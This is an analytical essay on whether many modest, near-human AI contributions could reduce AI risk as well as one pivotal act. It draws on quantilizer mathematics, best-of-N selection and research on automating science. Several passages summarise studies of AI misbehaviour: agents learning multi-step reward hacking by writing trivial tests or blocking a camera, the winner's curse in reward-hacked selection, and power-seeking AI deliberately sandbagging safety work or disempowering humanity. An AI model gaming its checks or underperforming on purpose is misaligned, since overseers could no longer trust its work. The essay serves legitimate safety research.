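# Large Benefits from Modest AI: Can Many Near-Human Contributions Replace One Decisive Feat?

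## The dispute over whether safety needs one decisive feat

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Many people in the field expect that some future system will be able to take control of the world from humanity, and they hope that earlier, weaker systems can help prevent this. They disagree about how much those earlier systems would have to do. One side holds that an AI must do something no human team could do, such as stopping every dangerous AI project on Earth, because after anything less the next project could still end in disaster. The other side holds that no single act has to be decisive, because enough finished experiments, repaired software and better vaccines could together reduce the danger, even if a skilled person could have produced any one of them.

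Modest AI is AI that people use to do work that a skilled human could plausibly have done, usually in much larger volume than humans could manage.

### How the two positions took shape

In November 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment research groups, began publishing a series of chat debates about how hard alignment is. In the first, held that September, Richard Ngo and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over what an aligned AI would be for. In what Yudkowsky took to be the best case, a very few developers would have artificial general intelligence (AGI) to themselves for between three months and two years. After that, too many people would have code that destroys the world once somebody turns its intelligence up, so somebody would have to perform "some feat" within that window to prevent this. To show how much power this would take,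 he gave the example of building self-replicating nanomachines that melt all GPUs, the chips that train and run AI. He did not propose actually doing this, and said he had a different act in mind that would be easier to align.

Yudkowsky thought the feat must be superhuman because if people could do it without superintelligence, they could do it now, and he knew of no such act. Ngo suggested that the feat might be to make progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky thought this was worse to ask for than nanotechnology, since it seemed to him to need an AI that writes AI code and models human psychology in great detail. According to MIRI's summary of the conversations, he claims that every pivotal act that looks workable to him needs a powerful non-human process that searches through possible futures and picks the high-scoring ones, and that such a process is very dangerous by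 default.

Yudkowsky restated the position in June 2022, in a long list of reasons for pessimism, and denied that any AI weak enough to be safe could do enough. Paul Christiano (2022) replied the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, but he called the notion of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided: "No particular act needs to be pivotal". He argued that aligned systems can reduce the risk by advancing alignment research, by demonstrating convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and by taking up the "free energy", the unused opportunities on which an unaligned AI might otherwise have grown explosively. He also objected that a laboratory with enough hard power to restrict the world's computers could dictate a new world order, and that existing states would correctly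 see it as a threat to their existence. Andrew Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, also wanted a large change of course, but not one brought about by a single person, institution or AI.

Joe Carlsmith (2025), in an essay on "AI for AI safety", credited both men and called the position a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts", meaning a very large assortment of undramatic actions by a very large number of people and AI systems. By then the other camp had also changed its position. As Carlsmith reads them, MIRI's leaders no longer hoped that AI would rescue humanity. They wanted a long pause, during which humans would enhance their own intelligence and then solve alignment themselves.

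### What counts as a pivotal act

Yudkowsky's definition of a pivotal act predates these debates and is much stricter than most current usage. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, a 2015 entry on a now-defunct reference site, defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The entry warns against stretching the term. Curing cancer and proving the Riemann Hypothesis don't qualify, because neither would make progress on the alignment problem. According to Arbital, strained arguments for calling something pivotal often treat it as one of many inputs into a large pool of good things. People stretched the term anyway, and the short essay *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* criticizes writers who use it for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. Carlsmith also defines it loosely, as an action that drastically improves the situation with respect to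 AI safety. A workable middle definition, and the one that matters for modest AI, is a single action, made possible by AI, that removes most of the danger from later AI.

Arbital explains the strict sense of "pivotal" with a deck of cards. Cards are dealt until an ace turns up. A red ace stands for a good superintelligence and a black ace for a bad one. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal, while one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is "highly desirable, but not pivotal".

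But the metaphor classifies cards one at a time, while the modest position is about their sum. Under the definition, eighty cards worth one percentage point each could do as much as the pivotal card. It is an open question whether eighty such cards exist, whether their effects add up, and whether they come up before an ace does.

One of Arbital's own examples of a pivotal act also resembles modest AI. An AI scans the brains of fifty human researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed, so that each does about 27 years of work in a single day. No step of their research needs to be superhuman. Arbital considers the event pivotal because nobody else has such copies, so the fifty can do years of research before anyone else makes much progress. Modest AI offers a comparable amount of human-level work, but the companies racing to build stronger systems have the same AI workers. Carlsmith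 describes this as two feedback loops, one in which AI labour makes AI more capable and one in which it makes AI safer. His strategy is for the safety loop to outpace or restrain the capability loop.

Two commenters on the essay about the term's meaning summarised the disagreement well. One compared AI safety to the safety of a nuclear power plant, which comes mostly from many layers of defence and hardly ever from a heroic intervention. The other replied that plenty of plans sound vaguely helpful but would not get the world out of danger even if they were all combined. The power plant comparison holds only in part, because a capable AI might look for gaps between the layers, and nothing inside a reactor does that.

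### Why cautious AI designs depend on the answer

If only an extraordinary feat helps, a family of careful designs is pointless. The explanation starts with an example from MIRI's *New paper: "Quantilizers"* (2015), which announced work by Jessica Taylor. Somebody tells an AI to make money on the stock market but forgets to say that it should not crash the market. An AI that looks for the most profitable plan has no reason to avoid a crash.

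A base distribution is the range of actions that a trusted source would produce, with their probabilities. For a careful human trader, it covers everything the trader might do in a day and how likely each course of action is. Mild optimization improves on that ordinary behaviour by a limited amount and then stops, for instance by trading the way the careful trader does on a good day. Strong optimization is search that reaches outcomes ordinary human behaviour would almost never produce. The plan that wrecks the market while making a fortune is an example. The best-known mild optimizer is Taylor's quantilizer, which ranks the actions in the base distribution by a stated goal and picks at random from the best fraction of them.

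Such an agent is attractive because it stays near behaviour people already understand. Arbital's *Mild optimization* adds that a quantilizer is less inclined than a maximizer to rewrite itself or build a more powerful optimizer. But the same entry notes that if good long-run outcomes are very improbable on the current course, a quantilizer will probably fall short of them.

Suppose, for illustration, that a careful human team would find a way to secure the world once in a trillion attempts. An agent that picks from the best thousandth of what such teams do would succeed at most once in a billion. On Yudkowsky's view of the odds, an agent this close to human behaviour is safe but too unlikely to secure the world to be useful.

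The calculation assumes that one attempt has to do the whole job, and Yudkowsky's short argument from 2021 makes a similar assumption. His argument covers results that are out of reach because nobody knows how to get them, but not those that are out of reach because the world has too few skilled people. Carlsmith's computer security example, in which AI labour might formally verify enough code as secure to change the security of the world at large, is of the second kind. An expert can verify one program, but no human workforce could verify all the programs that matter. If most of what safety lacks is labour, mild optimizers could supply it, but they probably could not supply a missing idea that people would almost never have, however many of them were running.

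### Modest use of immodest systems

It is no longer accurate to think of modest AI as AI that can't do much more than a person, though this was natural when Ngo and Yudkowsky had their debate. In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, as reported in Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. Kai Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that this is likely more Lean than humans have ever written. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*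 that both the statement and the proof are correct.

So "modest" now describes how people use an AI more than what it can do. A company that has such a model write software tests all day is using it modestly, but the model keeps its other abilities. This weakens one argument for the position, that modest AI is safe because it is too weak to do harm. The safety has to come from how people constrain and check the system.

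It is uncertain how far the mathematical ability carries over to other work. Yudkowsky called the Riemann Hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams accepts that he may be right, but says the skill may also not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, in which case models could prove the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding. In 2021, Yudkowsky had granted that a fairly shallow system might prove a theorem somewhat beyond human reach. He said this would be a plausible way to achieve safety if a machine-readable proof could save the world, but denied that helping to solve alignment is a similar task.

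### Five premises

The case for modest AI needs five things to be true, but not in every area at once. Carlsmith notes that AI may become useful for coordination, for example, at a lower level of capability than alignment research requires, and better computer security would be worth having even if automated alignment research failed.

1. Many mild steps stay safe while their benefits add up. A single step near ordinary human behaviour carries little risk, but a modest programme takes millions of steps, and small risks accumulate as well as small gains. Steps that each look ordinary can also form a sequence that no human would ever have carried out.

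2. Volume turns into progress. A thousand competent experiments help a field that is short of experiments, and may do little for one that is short of ideas or of people to read the results. Arbital's warning about large pools applies here: an AI that only proved theorems would advance mathematics, and mathematics can be useful for alignment, yet the effect on humanity's chances would probably be small beside all the other inputs. Christiano expected better. He thought AI would generate ideas, spot problems with them and propose changes well before it could double the pace of AI research, and that by the time it could do that, it could greatly accelerate alignment research too.

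3. Modest AI can do the tasks that matter. Carlsmith's list of candidates is long. It includes alignment experiments, monitoring for rogue AI, disease surveillance and vaccines, forecasting, and help with negotiating agreements and verifying that the parties keep them. His most worrying objection is that any AI capable enough to help seriously with these might also be in a position to disempower humanity. Ngo had argued that there is probably a lot of room between human intelligence and the level at which a system would decide to take over. Yudkowsky did not rule out getting useful work from a system at the bottom of that range, but he was already worried about one as able as Einstein.

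4. People can trust the combined results. Christiano thinks they often could, though he says his own hopes for alignment do not centrally rest on the point: in virtually every field of research and development, he argues, checking is much easier than generating. Lean proofs are the ideal case, since several independent programs can check every line. A claim that an AI system will behave well in situations nobody has tried has no such checker. Carlsmith lists two ways in which trust could fail: people may be unable to tell good safety work from bad, and AI systems that seek power may deliberately do safety work worse than other work. The second gets easier wherever people are bad at the first.

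5. All this comes in time and holds against stronger AI. Carlsmith gives the name "sweet spot" to the range of capability in which AI can greatly improve safety but cannot yet disempower humanity, given the precautions people take. Developers would have to reach it, stay in it for as long as they could, and spend a great deal of AI labour on safety while there. The skills that safety work needs may arrive later than the skills that speed up AI development, the time may be too short, or companies may not invest enough. Nor does the sweet spot last for ever if development continues. Carlsmith expects that with superintelligent agents people will have to rely at least partly on what the systems are motivated to do, because limits on their options will no longer be enough. He thinks it unclear whether humanity will get to benefit from a sweet spot at all, and especially unclear that it would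 do so for long.

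## How much many mild steps can gain, and what they risk

The case for modest AI depends on many mild steps staying safe while their benefits add up. Whether they can is partly a mathematical question. Jessica Taylor proved a limit on how much harm a quantilizer can do in one decision. A modest programme makes thousands or millions of decisions, and how well the limit protects against harm across all of them depends on how their harms combine.

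### The guarantee for one decision

The careful human trader from the earlier example takes action a with probability P(a), and U(a) is that action's score under the stated goal, which here is profit. A q-quantilizer, where q is a fraction between 0 and 1, ranks the actions by score and counts down from the most profitable until their total probability under P reaches q. It then picks one of these actions at random, keeping their relative probabilities, so each has probability P(a)/q and every other action has probability zero. (An action that straddles the cut-off gets whatever probability is left over.) At q = 1 the quantilizer imitates the trader. As q shrinks towards zero, it becomes a maximizer limited to actions the trader might conceivably take.

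So no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives this as a lemma, and the safety guarantee follows directly. Let c(a) ≥ 0 be the hidden cost of an action a, meaning any harm that the stated goal leaves out. The expected hidden cost is the sum of each action's probability times its cost. Since no probability grows by more than a factor of 1/q and no cost is negative, the expected hidden cost can't grow by more than that factor either.

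If the careful trader crashes the market on one day in a million, a 0.1-quantilizer crashes it on at most one day in 100,000. This bound holds even if every plan that crashes the market is profitable enough to land in the top tenth. It also holds without anyone listing the hidden harms or even knowing what they are.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy does better on these terms. If you want to guarantee that expected hidden cost grows by at most a factor of 1/q, whatever the hidden costs are, you have to cap the probability of every action at 1/q times its base probability, because all the hidden cost might come from a single action. Under that cap, you get the most profit by giving the most profitable actions as much probability as the cap allows and the rest none, which is what a quantilizer does.

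A more obvious design would subtract a penalty for unusual behaviour from each action's score and then take the single best action. Carey points out that when the range of actions is continuous, any strategy that settles on one action can do unlimited damage, because that action had practically no probability to begin with.

### When quantilizing is the right choice

The guarantee is relative to the base distribution, and its usefulness depends on what kind of thing the stated goal leaves out. Carey splits the true value of an action into the explicit score U and an implicit, unwritten part. The human demonstrations are good enough that the implicit part lowers the value by at most k on average. The idea is that a teacher may forget to mention a rule but will mostly follow it when demonstrating the job.

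Suppose first that the implicit part can make an action much worse than its score but never better. Then a quantilizer is worth at least its average score minus k/q, and no other strategy that stays within the demonstrated actions has a better worst case for the same q. For example, suppose an ordinary contribution scores 1 and hides an average harm of 0.05, so k is 0.05. Imitation is then worth at least 0.95. If contributions from the top tenth score 2 on average, a 0.1-quantilizer is worth at least 2 minus 0.5, or 1.5. If those from the top hundredth score 3, the guaranteed minimum for a 0.01-quantilizer is 3 minus 5, or -2. Each tenfold cut in q can multiply the hidden harm by ten, so the score would have to grow very fast to keep up.

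The guarantees change if unstated considerations can also make an action much better than its score. If the possible losses are limited but the possible gains are not, either plain imitation or plain maximizing gives the best guarantee, and quantilizing never does. If neither is limited, only imitation guarantees anything. For example, if ordinary human actions do a lot of unseen harm and about as much unseen good, a quantilizer could multiply the harm and happen to drop the actions that did the good. MIRI includes this among the weaknesses Taylor found, noting that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value.

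A task suits a quantilizer only if doing somewhat better than a person is enough. The goal or the demonstrations must capture everything important, and the AI must not crowd out large benefits that nobody has noticed. Small departures from ordinary behaviour must also raise the score enough to justify the added risk. Carey thought it was still unclear whether any realistic and potentially pivotal task meets these conditions. Writing tests for a piece of software plausibly meets them, but deciding which AI projects should exist almost certainly doesn't, because the unseen consequences could be good or bad and nobody can bound them.

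There is little experimental evidence on quantilizers. Carey tested them on three simple control problems and games with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, when the aim was to travel. Agents trained to maximize this score made the robot lean forward and fall over. Quantilizers beat the maximizers in all three, though they did less well against plain imitation. A 0.01-quantilizer clearly beat imitation on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two problems. One of these was a pinball game, the only one of the three where the theory offered a guarantee.

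Part of the gap arises because a real quantilizer learns from a sample of human behaviour and copies the best part of it imperfectly. How to train one properly is still an open problem, according to a reply to a reader in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization. Today's strongest models are certainly not quantilizers. For them, the mathematics can measure how far their output has moved from what a careful person would do, but it doesn't guarantee that they stay close.

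### What a bit costs

Bits of optimization measure how rare an outcome is under the base distribution, with each extra bit halving the probability. A one-in-a-thousand outcome is about ten bits. A q-quantilizer gains log₂(1/q) bits, which is about 3.3 when it picks from the top tenth and 6.6 when it picks from the top hundredth.

Suppose a perfect optimizer and its user share a long numbered list of random draws from the base distribution. A draw from the top fraction q usually appears within a small multiple of 1/q entries, so the optimizer only has to send that entry's number, which takes about log₂(1/q) bits, or three bits when q is 1/8. A quantilizer is therefore roughly as powerful as a perfect optimizer that can send only a message of that length.

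In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn argues that the natural way to build a quantilizer today is to take a language model trained on human text, sample it about 1/q times and keep the top answer. This gains log₂(1/q) bits, so ten bits take about a thousand samples and twenty take about a million. Because the gain is so small, Jermyn doubts that this method could compete with simply training a bigger model for longer.

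He also saw no net gain in safety. A quantilizer becomes more powerful than its underlying model only by producing outputs the model would rarely produce, and its safety guarantee weakens at the same rate. If someone asks for the work of a very capable biologist and filters the samples hard enough, the selected one might come from the model imitating a deceptive AI that poses as a biologist.

One commenter replied that quantilizers are supposed to be safer than a maximizer when the model they sample from has safe ordinary output and the task needs little filtering. They were never supposed to be safer than the model itself. The same commenter thought the statistical trade-off mattered less than the risk that the ordinary output isn't safe. This seems right, and it matters for modest AI in general. A tenfold increase in risk may be acceptable if the original risk is small, but we can't judge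 that if we don't know the original risk.

Jermyn's arithmetic counts heavily against a single great feat but only mildly against a large number of small contributions. Suppose again that a careful human team would secure the world once in a trillion attempts, a base probability of 10⁻¹². Selecting for such a success takes about 40 bits and on the order of a trillion samples, each of them a complete attempt. The guarantee then allows hidden costs to grow by a factor of 10¹², so if a careful team would cause a catastrophe even once in a trillion attempts, the guarantee doesn't rule out that the AI causes one every time.

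A thousand separate contributions, each from the top tenth of what a skilled person would do, need about ten drafts apiece, or 10,000 in all. Each contribution's expected hidden harm rises by at most a factor of ten. If quality follows a bell curve, contributions in the top tenth average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. A thousand of them add up to about 1,750 standard deviations of extra quality, compared with about seven for one contribution at the one-in-a-trillion level.

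But the comparison overstates what the thousand contributions are worth, because it assumes that value is spread evenly enough to add up. If the world needs one particular idea that a person would have once in a trillion tries, a thousand contributions from the top tenth will contain it with a probability of at most one in a hundred million. Finding that idea takes forty bits on a single job, and the few bits used on each of a thousand jobs can't be combined to supply them.

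### When the costs simply add

Suppose each contribution can do its own damage and the total damage is the sum. For example, an expert might fix a thousand unrelated programs, where each bad fix breaks only the program it is in. Then the expected hidden damage from a thousand quantilized contributions is at most ten times that from a thousand ordinary ones. The same factor of ten applies to any number of contributions.

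This is the strongest mathematical support for the modest position. An AI workforce could do an enormous amount of work that is somewhat better than the human average, and it would be at most ten times as dangerous as the same amount of average human work. But the danger of ordinary work grows with its volume, and people have never had to consider how safe human programmers would be if there were a thousand times as many of them. If one ordinary contribution in a million causes a serious accident, a thousand contributions carry a risk of about 0.1%, which quantilizing raises to at most 1%. With a million contributions, we should expect one accident from ordinary work and up to ten from quantilized work.

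Adding up costs across steps also requires that the expected cost of ordinary behaviour at every step stay below some fixed limit b, whatever happened in the steps before. A quantilizer's expected cost is then at most b/q at each step, and at most Tb/q over T steps. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* builds on an assumption of this type. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a standard model of decisions taken one after another, in which each action affects the situation that follows. The paper replaces the single unknown cost with an unknown penalty at each step, and gives an algorithm that finds the best policy in a reasonable time. Long sequences therefore aren't a computational obstacle if the assumption about costs is true.

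The base cost can easily rise as a quantilizer takes more steps. A careful programmer's edits are safe in the kind of code that careful programmers are used to. After five thousand slightly unusual edits, the code may be unlike anything a person has worked with, and an ordinary edit may break it. Each step was close to human behaviour, but together they led to a situation that human behaviour would hardly ever have produced. The quantilizer then multiplies a higher base cost than it started with.

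### When the costs combine

According to MIRI's summary of Taylor's paper, ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. This is because probabilities multiply. If each of a thousand steps can become ten times more likely than under the base distribution, the whole sequence can become up to 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times more likely. That factor is equivalent to about 3,300 bits, or some 400 characters of plain text, which is enough for a short computer program.

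Most harms don't depend on a thousand steps at once, but a harm that needs k particular steps to go wrong together can become up to 10ᵏ times as likely. Suppose one part of a computer system checks passwords, another limits how many guesses a visitor gets, and a third alerts the staff to an attack. Each part independently has a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, and an intruder can get in unnoticed only if all three are flawed. Under the base distribution, this happens in one system in a billion. If an AI writes each part separately and picks from the top tenth, each flaw can become as common as one in a hundred, and all three can occur together in one system in a million. A bound that assumed the harm from each step simply adds up would have allowed only one in a hundred million.

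Even if the chance that three particular parts are all flawed is only one in a million, the risk can be high in a large programme because flaws can combine in so many ways. Suppose a programme has a thousand parts, each flawed with probability one in a thousand, and any three flaws are enough for a disaster. Ordinary work then has about an 8% chance of disaster. If the flaw rate rises to one in a hundred, the chance is over 99%. This calculation overstates the risk in one respect, since most sets of three flaws in a real system have nothing to do with one another. But it also treats flaws as independent, and copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, which raises the risk.

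10ᵏ is a ceiling, reached only if the scoring rule favours the flaw at all k steps. A score for correct code would usually disfavour the flaw and make joint failures rarer than in human work. But a score that rewards short code or fast delivery could well favour leaving out a check three times in a row.

A planner that looks at the whole sequence of actions could also cause serious harm through individually mild steps. Taylor's example is a trading AI that buys or sells one share every minute, where each choice has a probability of one half under the base distribution. Another computer happens to record purchases as 0s and sales as 1s, and after a million trades it runs the resulting file as a program. The AI could spell out the code of a dangerous AI this way, with no single trade more than twice as likely as under the base distribution. Quantilizing each trade independently would practically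 never produce this, but the additive guarantee doesn't exclude it, because it only applies to the trades one by one.

One could avoid the problem by treating the whole programme as a single action and quantilizing that. The factor of ten then applies to every harm, joint or not, but it also applies to the gain. You get one programme from the top tenth of programmes, which is 3.3 bits of selection for all the work together, instead of a thousand contributions that are each from the top tenth. A guarantee against every possible joint harm therefore gives up nearly all of the benefit from volume.

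Training can teach a model to coordinate steps that would otherwise be independent. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studies multi-step reward hacking, where an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy and at least two of its steps are "jointly necessary but individually insufficient". In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards earlier steps for what they lead to later, taught it to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same right answer. Each test was fine by itself, but passing the whole set was no evidence that the code worked. In a toy grid world, an agent learned to block a camera so that it could score twice.

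The proposed remedy is to reward each step only for its immediate result and an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be, never for what actually happens afterwards. An agent trained this way gains nothing from setting up a trick for later. In the programming experiment, it scored lower on its own measured reward but did much better on good tests it had never seen. Even rough forecasts by the overseer worked reasonably well.

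The method suits modest AI because it asks people to judge every contribution as they would judge a colleague's. Farquhar and colleagues also describe its limits. It doesn't prevent a single bad step that earns a high reward, such as flattering the user. It removes an incentive, but a model might still have picked up a bad habit elsewhere. And the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't understand. In practice, the tricks can also come back if the overseer's approval starts to depend on results, and almost any organization would want to judge work by its results.

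### Picking winners

In practice, much of the selection happens outside the AI, when someone runs many attempts and keeps the one that looks best. Action a can win only if it is among the N attempts, and the chance of that is at most N times P(a). Best-of-N selection therefore has the same cap on each action's probability as a quantilizer with q = 1/N, and it adds at most log₂(N) bits of optimization.

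Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that a formula many papers had used for the average distance between the selected output and the base distribution is only an upper limit. The formula, log(n) − (n−1)/n in natural logarithms, comes to about 8.5 bits for a thousand attempts. The true distance can be much smaller. If a model has only two equally likely answers, even a million attempts produce a distance of at most one bit. Attempts that are near copies of each other add little optimization and little benefit.

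Choosing the best of many mildly optimized outputs adds further bits of optimization to those from the mild steps. If each of a hundred drafts already comes from the top tenth of the base distribution, the best of them can be a thousand times likelier than under that distribution. This added optimization is easy to overlook in a research programme where nobody thinks of a leaderboard as an optimizer. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, the top method was the best of roughly 150, a selection of as much as seven bits.

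If the score were perfect, quality would only rise as N grows, but with an imperfect score, the winner is more and more likely to be an attempt that scored too high by accident. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is usually somebody who overestimated the item. They proved that, under common conditions, true quality has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. It may rise all the way or fall from the start, but in practice it often rises and then declines. The theorem supports stopping early, but finding the peak still requires some access to true quality.

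Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, showed that how accurate the score needs to be depends on coverage, which measures how much likelier good answers must become than they are under the base distribution. Coverage is 100 for a policy that always answers from its top hundredth, and 10¹² for the feat with a base probability of 10⁻¹². They proved that every selection method has cases where it falls short of the best achievable result by at least a quarter of the square root of coverage multiplied by the score's typical error on ordinary answers.

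To keep this unavoidable shortfall under 0.1 on a quality scale from 0 to 1, a score for selecting from the top hundredth can be off by up to 0.04 on ordinary answers, while a score for selecting the great feat can be off by only 0.0000004. Finding the feat by search therefore requires a nearly perfect way of recognizing it. People can hope to build a test for routine work that is accurate to within a few per cent, but nobody has a measure of "this plan secures the world" that is accurate to within a few parts in ten million. This may be the strongest argument for mild steps, because it holds even if the AI has no bad intentions.

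The same problem appears in robots at the level of single movements. In a recent study of reward hacking, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a robot policy propose up to 75 movements at a time in simulation, and a verifier chose among them by predicting what each would do. They then deliberately added errors to the verifier. With a perfect verifier, going from one candidate to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 49.8% and cut the share of runs with a safety violation from 10.3% to 4.5%. With the faulty verifiers, the same change raised safe completion to 47.0% and cut violations only to 9.1%. Selection still helped on average, but the errors removed about four fifths of the improvement in violations.

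This happens because more candidates give the verifier more chances to misclassify an unsafe movement as safe. In one comparison, the verifier could pick only movements that it predicted to be safe, but it picked unsafe ones in 95 decisions when it had five candidates and in 161 when it had 75. No rule that relies on the verifier's own predictions can filter out these errors. In some groups of tasks, more search made the results worse. Safe completion in one group fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75, though the researchers singled out these groups because the effect was strong there.

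The same study includes something close to a test of mild against strong selection. The robot chose at random among 75 movements, with a preference for high scores, instead of always taking the top-scoring one. With one type of faulty verifier, this raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% and lowered violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. The gains were modest, and no single strength of preference worked best for every type of error. Huang and colleagues proved that their more elaborate method, which holds back where the score is uncertain, doesn't get worse as N grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) similarly marks down answers that look unlike the model's typical output, because the score is reliable only on typical ones. All of these methods give up some apparent quality to stay close to familiar options, as a quantilizer does.

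### How small steps rebuild a large one

The great feat needed a trillion attempts because somebody had to achieve it in a single step. Suppose instead that it divides into four stages, that each has a base probability of one in a thousand once the previous one is in place, and that people can recognize each stage when it is reached. They can then make a thousand attempts at the first stage, keep the best, and start the next thousand from there. Four rounds take 4,000 attempts in total and have about a one in six chance of achieving the feat. With 3,000 attempts per round, the chance is about four in five.

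| Arrangement | Attempts | Optimization | Limit on growth of hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feat with base probability 10⁻¹² | about 10¹² | 40 bits | 10¹² |
| 1,000 separate contributions, each from the top tenth | 10,000 | 3.3 bits each | 10, if costs add |
| The same 1,000, with a harm that needs k of them together | 10,000 | up to 3.3k bits on that harm | 10ᵏ |
| Four rounds, each starting from the best of the last 1,000 attempts | 4,000 | up to 40 bits | 10¹² |

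The last row shows that the kind of feat Yudkowsky describes may not need a single enormous search if it has intermediate stages and people can tell good ones from bad, as in most engineering. But the result is just as far from ordinary human behaviour as if one powerful optimizer had found it, and the guarantee on hidden harm gives just as little protection. A draft can win the first round because of an accidental flaw that makes it look good, and everything in the later rounds then builds on that flaw.

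Whether a programme stays mild therefore depends more on how its steps connect than on how clever any one of them is. Carlsmith's example of verifying a great deal of software is close to the favourable case, because the proofs don't depend on one another and a mistake in one mostly doesn't affect the rest. A project is close to the unfavourable case when AI workers train a model, pick the best version, use it to help train the next one and repeat this fifty times, even if a competent engineer could have done any single round.

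Between these extremes, people can limit the connections between steps. They can judge each step on its own merits, as in the *MONA* experiments, and keep contributions separate where nothing forces them together. Between rounds, they can add a check that played no part in the selection, because an attempt that won by exploiting a flaw in one score is not especially likely to get past an unrelated check. In the best case, the check catches the flaw and returns the project to a point where ordinary human work is safe, and the count of bits restarts from zero.

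Under Carey's bound, optimization can multiply the hidden cost by up to 1/q, so a check good enough to leave no hidden cost makes even strong optimization harmless. Lean proofs come close to this ideal, even when they look nothing like what a person would write, but most safety work has no such checker. For that work, staying close to what careful people do is worth the loss of power, but it only helps if someone tracks the distance from what those people do over the whole programme, not just from one step to the next.

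## How a large volume of AI work becomes faster progress

A company that has trained one AI model can run thousands of copies of it at the same time, each reading and writing much faster than a person and working around the clock. A person or a program then has to check what the copies produce, discard the bad parts and combine the rest. AI has lowered the cost of producing work, but the cost of checking and combining it has fallen mostly where a computer can do those jobs. Many experiments in the physical world still take about as long as they always did.

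### The part that doesn't speed up

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80% of the work run 100 times faster without changing the rest. The fast part shrinks from 80 days to 0.8, but the other 20 days remain, so the whole project runs only 4.8 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI would leave those 20 days, which limits the gain to a factor of five. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Doubling the speed of the slow part as well would cut the total to 10.8 days, about 9.3 times faster than at the start. Once AI has sped up most of a project, hiring another laboratory technician to speed up the remaining work can therefore help more than adding many more AI agents.

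The calculation assumes a fixed mix of work, but researchers can change the mix. For example, they might run a thousand simulations to choose one experiment to run in the laboratory. Economists' growth models often use the Cobb–Douglas form, which assumes that one input can partly replace another. Under that assumption, speeding up an 80% share of the work a hundredfold multiplies output by 100 to the power 0.8, or about 40. Whether the gain is closer to 5 or to 40 depends on how well fast work can replace slow work. It often can in software research, although large experiments still need time on scarce computers, but it mostly can't in a vaccine trial that has to follow people for two years.

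For ordinary science, the evidence so far seems closer to the lower figure. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, who reported that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research. If they work 45 hours a week, this amounts to a speed-up of about 1.2 times. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Respondents also described spending a lot of time verifying AI output, and a drift towards safer questions. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, which covers the same survey, that AI helps less in the laboratory.

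Amdahl's law would lead you to expect a growing backlog. If a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month and AI raises its monthly supply from ten to twenty, it will have 120 untested ones after a year and no more results than before. The extra ideas can still help, but only if the scientists can tell which are promising. If quality follows a bell curve and they always test the better half, the average tested hypothesis will be 0.8 standard deviations better than before.

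Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics who use ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. The scientists followed up on the AI's output after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed more expertise. Even so, 98% of those who answered a survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. Both studies describe people using an assistant, so they are only weak evidence of what happens when an organization runs thousands of agents and reorganizes its work around them.

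### More workers and faster workers

Even when AI can do all of the work itself, output doesn't grow in proportion to the number of AI workers. In the growth models that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, the output of new ideas depends on the number of researchers raised to some power, usually between 0 and 1. If the exponent is 0.5, 100 times as many researchers produce 10 times the output. An exponent of 0.3 would give about 4 times the output, and 0.75 about 32 times.

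One reason for the loss is that people working in parallel duplicate each other's work. If 100 researchers each choose at random among 100 equally promising problems, they will cover only about 63 of them. A manager could assign the problems instead, but this is harder when nobody has listed them yet. Copies of one model are also likely to favour the same ideas. Human scientists may already be converging in a similar way. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* that AI tools help individual careers while the focus of science as a whole narrows.

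Additional attempts also bring diminishing returns when only the best one counts. If the quality of attempts follows a bell curve, the best of 100 is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is about 3.9 above it. The second hundredfold increase in attempts therefore adds only 1.4 standard deviations.

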